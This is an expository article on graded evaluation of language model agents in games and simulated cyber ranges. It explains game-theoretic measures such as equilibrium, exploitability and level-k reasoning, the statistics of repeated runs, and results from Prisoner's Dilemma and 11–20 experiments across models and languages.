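# Testing language model agents at graded levels of complexity in games and cyber scenarios

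## How scenarios are graded and agents scored

A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps, by using software tools or choosing from a list of legal moves. In graded testing, researchers run the agent through several versions of one scenario that differ in a single feature, and record how its behaviour changes. This feature, called the complexity axis, may be the number of hidden cards in a betting game, the number of machines in a simulated company network, or the presence of a defender. The measures come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, and many of the scenarios come from computer security.

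A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the task, carries out the actions the model picks, feeds back the results and keeps the loop going. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold, and its results show that the scaffold can affect the score. The same coding model fixed 31.4% of 500 software faults under a minimal scaffold and 34.4% under the scaffold its developers had trained it on.

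Security testers began with capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that an agent passes by finding a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a larger, simulated computer network where people or agents can practise attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses both. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even expert-level flag tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that public flag tasks lack realism and rarely include the monitoring a real intruder would face.

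### What a single score leaves out

Suppose two agents each pass 60% of a test whose tasks are half easy and half hard. One might pass 60% of each half, while the other passes every easy task and only 20% of the hard ones. Anyone planning to use them on hard tasks would want to see separate scores for the easy and hard tasks.

A fixed test becomes less useful over time because, once many models pass 90% of its tasks, it no longer separates the best of them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) and most of the field call this saturation. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests built to stay hard for years now saturate within months. This is happening to cyber tests too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that two models achieved near-100%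 success on the longest tasks in one of UK AISI's suites. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. When a test is saturated, a graph of success against difficulty is a flat line near the top and doesn't show where performance would start to fall.

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, distorts scores more subtly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes as developers scraping the test files, scraping blog posts that explain the answers, or training, sometimes deliberately, on question sets that resemble the test. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact copies will miss some contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that easy items are more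 likely than hard ones to appear in training data. An agent may therefore pass the easy levels of a graded test partly from memory and face the hard levels without that help, in which case the drop in its score overstates the effect of difficulty.

Testers can keep their test material secret or keep generating more of it. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, instead built a generator of new card games, which they measure on five axes of complexity. They argue that fixed sets of games not only suffer from saturation and contamination but also fail to show how performance changes as the environment changes.

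### A game with two servers

A small example illustrates the basic terms of game theory. A network has two servers. Server A is worth 3 to an attacker and server B is worth 1. The defender can guard only one server, and the attacker picks a target without knowing which one is guarded. The attacker gains the target's value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise.

| Attacker's payoff | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
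|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker attacks B | 1 | 0 |

A payoff is the number a player tries to maximize, or minimize if it is a penalty. Here the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, $u_{\text{att}} = -u_{\text{def}}$, so the game is zero-sum.

A player can follow a pure strategy, always doing the same thing, or a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards A and $q$ the probability that the attacker attacks A. The attacker's expected payoff is

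$$u(q,p) = 3q(1-p) + (1-q)p.$$

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given strategy of the other players. In the notation of Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, where $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s strategy and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's,

$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

Attacking A earns $3(1-p)$ and attacking B earns $p$, so the attacker's best response is whichever is larger. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies $\sigma^*$ in which every player is already playing a best response, so that nobody gains by changing alone:

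$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i'.$$

In the server game this requires each side to leave the other indifferent. Setting $3(1-p) = p$ gives $p = 3/4$: the defender guards A three times in four. For the attacker, the defender's loss from guarding A, $1-q$, must equal its loss from guarding B, $3q$, which gives $q = 1/4$. The attacker mostly goes for the cheap server, because the defender mostly guards the expensive one. The attacker's average gain is then 0.75, the value of the game, written $v^*$. It is the least to which the defender can hold the attacker and also the most the attacker can guarantee itself:

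$$v^* = \max_q \min_p u(q,p) = \min_p \max_q u(q,p) = 0.75.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from any other (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*). A tester can therefore judge one player's strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent's strategy comes from. Other games generally lack these properties.

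Many conflicts in security have an order of moves. In a Stackelberg game one side commits first, and the other sees the commitment and responds. If the defender commits to a strategy $\sigma_D$, its problem is

$$\sigma_D^* \in \arg\max_{\sigma_D} u_D\big(\sigma_D, BR_A(\sigma_D)\big),$$

where $BR_A$ is the attacker's best response. What the attacker sees is the defender's odds, and it still has to guess where the guard is on a given day. With the two servers the answer is again $p = 3/4$, since in a zero-sum game announcing the equilibrium odds costs the defender nothing. Where one side's loss is not the other's gain, committing first can change the result. Pita and colleagues applied such a model to patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in work published in 2008, a case that Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, treat as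 foundational.

Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, cautions that real cyber conflicts are often brief and that both sides have limited information and are still learning, so they may never settle at an equilibrium. This makes equilibrium less reliable as a forecast, but it remains a useful benchmark because $p = 3/4$ limits the defender's average loss to 0.75 against any attacker.

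Zero-sum games also leave no room for cooperation. For that, researchers use social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating though all do better if all cooperate. Say two firms share a network, and each can pay 2 for a repair that saves both firms 1.5. If both pay, each ends up with 1. If neither pays, each gets 0. A firm that lets the other pay alone gets 1.5, and the one that paid gets −0.5. In the usual notation the payoffs satisfy

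$$T > R > P > S,$$

with $T$ for defecting alone (1.5), $R$ for mutual cooperation (1), $P$ for mutual defection (0) and $S$ for cooperating alone (−0.5). Refusing to pay is the best response whatever the other firm does, and it leaves both worse off than paying would.

### Four ways to grade a scenario

A tester can change the rules or payoffs, the size (states, hosts, players or steps), the information and wording, or the opponent. The server game allows all four kinds of change, and because its solution is known, the tester also knows how each change affects the right answer.

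| Change | Version of the game | Best probability of guarding A | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A worth 3, B worth 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Payoffs | B now worth 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Size | Nine servers worth 1 beside A | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Information | Attacker sees where the guard is | 1 | 1 |
| Wording | Vaults and thieves, same numbers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Opponent | Attacker always attacks A | 1 | 0 |

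The wording row is the cleanest test. The mathematics stays the same, so if an agent guards differently when the servers are renamed vaults, the wording caused the change. In most of the other rows, a good agent should change its behaviour, so a tester would learn little from recording only that it changed.

The size row shows why testers have to check whether increasing a property such as network size makes a scenario harder. With two servers, a crude defender that always guards A loses 1 per round, against 0.75 for perfect play. With ten servers, it loses at most 1, against 0.96 for perfect play, so the crude rule is almost optimal. The larger version penalises this mistake less, and an agent that made it would appear to improve with complexity. People's guesses about difficulty are a weak guide. According to NIST's *New Report*, NIST researchers analysed 22 models on a set of expert science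 questions and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers and how hard the questions were for the models.

Every version of a scenario uses the same model, scaffold, instructions, tools, opponent and compute limit, except for the feature being varied. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* is a software package made partly to produce such versions. A tester describes a cyber scenario in two configuration files and can then create variants that change, for example, the prompt or the tools.

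It is easy to overlook the limit on computation, which testers usually set in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Working with the testing company Irregular, UK AISI found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow, and solved tasks that no model had solved before. A budget that is ample for a small network may therefore be too small for a large one. If the agent fails on the large network, the tester cannot tell whether the network was too complex or the agent ran out of tokens. Enlarging a network also changes other features of the test, since a description of ten servers is longer than a description of two. Changes to strictly one feature are rare outside small games, and often the best a tester can do is report what else changed.

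### Regret and exploitability

Regret is how much less a decision earned than the best decision available. For player $i$ in a strategy profile $\sigma$, Wellman and colleagues write it as

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

Regret depends on the opponent actually present. Exploitability depends on the worst opponent possible: it is how much an ideal adversary gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game. For the defender,

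$$e(p) = \max_q u(q,p) - v^* = \max\{3(1-p),\ p\} - 0.75.$$

A defender that always guards A loses 1 per round to an attacker that targets B, so its exploitability is 0.25. One that guards each server half the time loses 1.5 per round to an attacker that targets A, so its exploitability is 0.75. Randomising evenly is therefore three times as exploitable here as always guarding A, even though it looks more sophisticated.

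The two measures can disagree sharply. Against an attacker that always attacks A, the always-A defender loses nothing and has zero regret, while the equilibrium defender leaves A open a quarter of the time, loses 0.75 on average and has a regret of 0.75. The exploitable strategy therefore scores better in this match. Testing against an expert opponent does not solve this. The equilibrium attacker attacks A a quarter of the time, and every defender loses exactly 0.75 against it, so they all get the same score.

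*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact exploitability because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Leduc poker, a miniature card game. A trained agent lost to a near-perfect player by only 0.72 per game, but an ideal adversary could have won 4.78 from it, summed over both seats. That is slightly more than the 4.74 the adversary could have won from a player that moves at random.

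Papers also define exploitability differently. Cloud and colleagues measure one player's strategy against $v^*$, as above. Timbers and colleagues add up the shortfalls of all players and divide by the number of players. If attacker and defender both choose evenly, their separate exploitabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the average is 0.5. The average is more practical to compute because the value of the game cancels out of the sum, leaving only a best response for each side to find. Here the attacker's best response earns 1.5 and the defender's best response concedes 0.5, and the difference is the same total of 1.

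Exploitability does not fully measure strength. Timbers and colleagues remark that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

One run of the server game shows only whether the defender guarded A or B, so it cannot show whether the defender guards A with probability 3/4. If an agent guards A in 15 runs out of 20, testers can estimate its true rate with a 95% confidence interval. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it, such an interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100 if testers repeated the whole experiment many times. For 15 out of 20, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.89, and a true rate of 0.53 would mean an exploitability of 0.66. For 300 out of 400, the interval narrows to roughly 0.71 to 0.79, and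 the exploitability for any rate in that range is at most about 0.13.

Pass-or-fail tests also need to be repeated. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 coding tasks, and an agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the task. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which describes this work, detecting a real gain of 2 points took about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point took about 36. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

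With $c$ successes in $m$ runs of a task, two further statistics become available:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

The pass@k score estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of $k$ attempts at a task, and pass^k estimates the chance that it succeeds in all $k$. Both are averaged over tasks. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested passed 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five.

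Repeating runs on the same scenarios does not make up for having too few scenarios. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculated that, on one set of programming problems, repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. For the same reason, NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a broader interval. If a graded test has only one large network at its top level, a thousand runs would measure the agent's behaviour on that network precisely but give little basis for a claim about large networks in general.

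### Scoring when nobody can solve the game

The measures differ in how much of a solution they require. An average payoff requires only a scoring rule, while regret requires the payoffs of the actions not taken. Computing exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game for a best response, and measuring the distance from equilibrium play requires the equilibrium itself. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points, so an exact search is infeasible. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an adversary to approximate the best response. Such an adversary can miss weaknesses, so its winnings are a lower bound on the true exploitability.

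A realistic network may have no payoff table to search, but empirical game-theoretic analysis can build one by simulation. As Wellman and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a set of strategies, play them against each other in a simulator, record the average payoff of each combination in a table, and analyse the table as a game. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies this method to repeated pricing games. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) argues that there is little alternative to this approach for language model agents, because their inner workings are hard to model explicitly, and calls for controlled settings and repeated experiments.

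The result holds only for the strategies in the table. Suppose a tester tried only two defenders on the two servers, one that always guards B and one that guards each server half the time. In the table's equilibrium, the attacker would always attack A and gain 1.5 on average, twice the true value of the game, because the table includes no defender that guards A more often than B.

In cyber scenarios, testers usually use simpler counts. For flag tasks, they report the success rate at each level of difficulty. For ranges, they also count the steps an agent completes, which helps them compare agents that never reach the end. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished a 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A step count treats every step as equal, though one step may take an expert minutes and another most of a day. Time horizons address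 this by measuring the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability.

When agents play each other, testers can compress the results into ratings. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each player a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the results at once. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (*ArtifactArena*, 2026). Only the gaps matter, so *The Token Games* (2026) fixes one model at 1000 and measures the others relative to it. Shadarevian and colleagues use chips instead of wins. They model the margin between two players as $\alpha_i - \alpha_j$ plus noise, where $\alpha$ is a player's strength in chips per game, so a heavy loss counts for more than a narrow one.

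Elo-style ratings assume that a single scale of strength can predict results between any two players, which is not always true. In *CHSM8* (2026), a chess model was rated 1890 against a standard chess engine, while two rival models were rated 2001 and 2021. The Elo formula predicts that it would score about 35% and 32% against these rivals, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. A rating also ranks players only relative to others in the pool, all of whom may be highly exploitable.

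### Capability and tendency

Capability is what an agent can do, and tendency is what it chooses to do. When asked, an agent might correctly work out that the defender should guard A three times in four, but then guard A in every one of a hundred rounds. It has shown that it can find the right strategy, but also a tendency to play one with an exploitability of 0.25. The gap may also come from difficulty with randomising. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that language model agents have trouble carrying out randomised strategies reliably without extra mechanisms. A tester could add a random-number tool to the scaffold and see whether the agent still guards A every time.

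Most cyber tests are designed to measure capability. UK AISI ran the tests behind the Zero Energy results with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and it states that the scores do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, defines maturity levels in which a system must first show that it can solve a task and, at the next level, that it will not act outside the task's bounds.

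Capabilities and tendencies require different evidence. One unaided success establishes a capability, provided the agent did not simply remember the answer, while repeated failures may only mean that the budget was too small or the scaffold poor. A tendency is a frequency, so measuring it takes many runs, preferably under several prompt wordings. Games differ in which of the two they reveal. If testers tell an agent to maximise its payoff in a zero-sum game, a low score mostly reflects limited capability. In a social dilemma, an agent that refuses to cooperate may understand the game perfectly, and ranking agents by who earned more can hide that they all did badly. *SocialGym* (2026) keeps its cooperative games off the main leaderboard and warns that their win rates describe relative outcomes, not how often the players succeeded together.

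## Small games whose correct answer is known

When each player has only two choices, a tester can work out the right strategy by hand and easily check whether an agent follows it. It is harder to find out why an agent departs from it, because the agent may have miscalculated, pursued something besides the payoff, or been influenced by a detail of the prompt. Researchers have had this problem with two-choice games that model cyber conflicts and with number games that measure how many steps ahead an agent reasons.

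### Two cyber conflicts as two-choice games

FAIRGAME is a software framework for playing language models against each other. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), a tester lists the payoffs, moves, number of rounds, models, languages and personalities in a configuration file, and the framework runs every combination. Daniele Proverbio and colleagues used it in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* to run two games that security researchers often use as models.

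In one small game, two agents each pick one of two options. Agent 1 wins if the picks match, and Agent 2 wins if they differ. This one-shot zero-sum game is a common model of radio jamming and of malicious circuits hidden in hardware. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so at equilibrium each agent picks each option half the time, and both break even on average.

The other is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. It can represent organisations that repeatedly decide whether to share threat intelligence. The payoffs are penalties, which each agent is prompted to minimise. Each cell gives the agent's own penalty first.

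| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Agent chooses B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A dominates, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. If the other agent chooses A, an agent loses 6 by choosing A and 10 by choosing B. If the other agent chooses B, it loses 0 by choosing A and 2 by choosing B. Yet two agents that both choose A lose 6 each, when they could have lost only 2 each by both choosing B. Choosing A is therefore defection and choosing B is cooperation.

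If both agents know that the game lasts ten rounds, backward induction extends this argument to the whole game. Both defect in the tenth round because no later round can be affected. Nothing done in the ninth round can then change the tenth, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Each agent ends with a total penalty of 60, compared with 20 if both had cooperated in every round.

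In some of the games, however, the prompt left out the number of rounds, and there the theory gives no single answer. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and the other agent cooperates until it meets one defection and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout costs $2/(1-\delta)$ on average. Defecting from the start costs nothing in the first round and 6 in every later one, or $6\delta/(1-\delta)$ in all. Cooperation is at least as good whenever

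$$2 \le 6\delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

An agent that believes the game has an even chance of continuing can therefore cooperate without making a mistake. The article nevertheless treats mutual defection as the solution to the repeated game in general. It is doubtful that language models weigh the future this way. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the probability that the game would continue, which strongly affects how much people cooperate.

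Proverbio and colleagues varied the language of the prompt (English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese), a line telling each agent that it was cooperative or selfish, and whether the prompt gave the number of rounds. Agents saw the history of play but could not talk to each other. There were 18 configurations, each repeated ten times in five languages with four models, which makes 7,200 decisions per round of play. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, all of them now old. (The methods section of an earlier draft lists Gemini 1.5 instead of Claude, but its results are for Claude.)

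To compare the models' stability, the researchers used measures that come with FAIRGAME. Internal variability is the variance of all of a model's outcomes $y$, and cross-language inconsistency is the part that comes from changing the language:

$$I_V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{Z_I}, \qquad C_I = \frac{\mathrm{Mean}_{b,c}\big(\mathrm{Var}_a(\mathrm{Mean}_d(y_{a,b,c,d}))\big)}{Z_C}.$$

To compute $C_I$, one averages the outcomes over rounds ($d$), takes the variance of these averages across languages ($a$), and then averages the variances over personality pairings ($b$) and over whether the number of rounds was known ($c$). The $Z$ terms only rescale the scores.

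Proverbio and colleagues scored how stable four models were across languages in two-choice games, with higher scores meaning greater stability. In the zero-sum game, GPT-4o scored 1, Claude 0.58, Llama 0.46 and Mistral Large 0.29. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o had the lowest score of the four, 0.37, and Claude the highest, 0.79. In the published article, Proverbio and colleagues still recommend GPT-4o and Llama for security tasks that need repeatable answers.

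Internal variability is even harder to interpret. Perfect play in the matching game is a coin toss, whose results vary as much as possible, yet the article treats a low variability score as good. The average payoff doesn't help much either, because with only ten repetitions, two perfect players would average anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 about 98% of the time, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The clearest departures from equilibrium are the cases with almost no variation, such as GPT-4o in French when both agents were cooperative, because an opponent could have predicted the choice.

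In the dilemma, agents mostly defected. Penalties were generally lower in English and when the number of rounds was unknown. Pairs of Claude agents with cooperative personalities had the lowest penalties of any model in English but the highest in every other language. Selfish pairs of Mistral agents received lower penalties than cooperative pairs, while Llama showed nearly the reverse pattern. Over the ten rounds, penalties fell for Claude, Llama and Mistral, while GPT-4o began fairly cooperatively and then cooperated less.

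These findings are more about abstract games than cyber conflict, since the prompts mention no network, attacker or defender. The dilemma prompt tells the traditional story of two people arrested for a crime and held in separate cells, and that story affects the results.

### The same dilemma with 2026 models

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reran the ten-round dilemma with newer models and the same penalties, languages and personality lines. Each model played against itself and was always told the number of rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices, which backward induction predicts will be zero in every cell. Each cell covers 40 games.

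| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 37 | 26 | 69 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86 | 55 | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 78 | 81 | 70 | 83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 37 | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 88 | 80 | 99 | 54 | 84 |

Differences in how models cooperate across languages may partly reflect a flaw in the prompts. Han and colleagues, who deliberately kept the original FAIRGAME prompts unchanged, point out that the Arabic and Chinese versions call the numbers penalties but then tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that took this goal literally and tried to make its number large would find that B dominates, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but B would now be defection. A tester who still counted B as cooperation would record such an agent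 as highly cooperative. The 2025 experiments used the same framework, so their Arabic and Chinese results may have the same flaw.

The English, French and Vietnamese prompts do not have this contradiction, but behaviour still differed between them. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of choices in English and 50% in Vietnamese, a gap too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. Language or something about the translation therefore affects behaviour, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

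The personality lines also had odd effects. Across all the study's conditions, Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% of the time when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the crime story leaves unclear whether a cooperative prisoner cooperates with the partner or the police. If so, Qwen3 was following its instruction in a sense that the payoff table does not capture. The same ambiguity could explain why Mistral's selfish pairs did better than its cooperative ones in 2025.

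In the main experiment, a cleaner test of wording, Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. Every comparison between A and B comes out as before, so the theory predicts no change. But the cooperation rates of all five models changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45% and Qwen3's from 40% to 49%, while GPT-5.4 Nano's ranged from 44% to 68% and Gemini's from 68% to 87%. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time with penalties at one hundredth of their original size and 91% of the time with penalties doubled. The average across the five models moved by only 15 percentage points because their changes went in different directions and partly cancelled out.

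The prediction of no change assumes that an agent cares only about the penalties. Grok became less cooperative when the penalties were tiny, which a dislike of betraying a partner would not explain, since that dislike might matter relatively more at small scales and make an agent more cooperative. Small decimals may also be harder for the models to process. Han and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. Grok's 91% does not measure a fixed tendency to cooperate, since the same game in different units gives 27%.

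Models still deviate from the equilibrium when the crime story is removed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral, randomised labels. Each player earned 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People playing the game once cooperate about 37% of the time.

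The last round is the most informative, because defecting there gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does and nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro evidently took the ending into account. Opus 4.6 may have put some value on cooperating for its own sake, or it may not have applied the argument about the last round. Affonso notes that the design cannot rule out the second explanation.

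Gemini 3 Pro also departed from equilibrium in its first nine rounds, but this was not necessarily a mistake. One of the fixed opponents in these experiments played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, an agent that defects in every round earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that cooperates nine times and then defects earns $9 \times 3 + 5 = 32$, the highest possible total. The equilibrium strategy earns less than half as much because it is designed for an opponent that also defects throughout.

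These rates also change quickly between models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Han and colleagues found a rate of 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano in English, far above GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%, but the two tests differed in model version, prompt, personality lines and opponents, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the gap.

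### Level-k reasoning

A cooperation rate is a poor measure of how far ahead an agent thinks. Behavioural economists describe this depth of reasoning with level-k models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) defines a level-0 player as one that does not think strategically, a level-1 player as one that gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player as one that gives the best response to level 1, and so on.

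Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game in 2012 to measure these levels in people. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. A player who ignores the bonus requests 20.

| Level | Expects the other to request | Requests | Earns if right |
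|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 38 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 37 |

The requests continue down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20, and the sequence starts again. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which both players make fixed requests.

There is an equilibrium in random requests. Asking for 20 always earns exactly 20, so every other request that players use at equilibrium must also earn 20 on average:

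$$s + 20 \times P(\text{other requests } s+1) = 20.$$

Setting $s = 19$ gives a 5% probability of requesting 20, and $s = 18$ gives a 10% probability of requesting 19. Continuing down to $s = 15$ gives probabilities of 15%, 20% and 25% for 18, 17 and 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

If the opponent is a level-1 player who always asks for 19, the best response is 18, which earns 38. The equilibrium mix earns only 19.75 on average. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a two-choice game in which equilibrium play loses 1/6 on average against an opponent that chooses at random, while the best response gains 0.5.

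Liu and colleagues estimated how deeply models reason instead of how much they earned. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play 30 rounds of each of 15 games with two or three choices, and found the mixture of reasoning levels that best fitted each model's choices. With the basic prompt, the models' average levels were between 0.66 and 1.13. Showing the models the full history of play raised all six averages, the highest to 1.54. Letting them discuss the game with another copy of the same model lowered five of the six averages.

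Such estimates depend on which games are used, because players at different levels can make the same choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every player from level 1 upwards defects, so no number of defections can distinguish level 1 from level 4. The estimates also depend on what a level-0 player does. CHBench assumes that level-0 players choose at random, whereas in the 11–20 game they ask for 20, so level 1 has a different meaning in each case.

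### Opponents from level 0 to level 9

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, avoided the problem of shared answers by building games in which each level has its own. If $a^{(k)}$ is the level-$k$ choice, they require

$$a^{(k)} = BR\big(a^{(k-1)}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad a^{(i)} \ne a^{(j)} \text{ for all different levels } i, j \text{ up to the deepest tested}.$$

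They also changed the familiar numbers, so that an agent could not simply recall a published solution.

| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Request 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose. The higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 |
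| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the two demands total 20 or less. Otherwise the lower demand receives 80% of its amount and the higher gets nothing | 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, then 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour or 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

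In the first three games, an agent could work out one or two steps and then continue the pattern without reasoning further about the opponent. In the ring game, continuing the pattern eventually gives the wrong choice. The correct choices fall by 3 until they reach 11 and then jump to 18, because 18 with the smaller bonus earns 21, while 8 with the larger bonus earns only 18.

The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so correct play ranged from level 1 to level 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the agent got no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. (Shadarevian and colleagues' generated card games also compare disclosed with hidden opponents.) The past moves contained random errors, and errors that lost more payoff were less likely. Zhang and Sarkar tried three amounts of this noise. Each model played every combination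 of game, opponent and condition 20 times.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with the opponent described and then with only past moves at the lowest noise level.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
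| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

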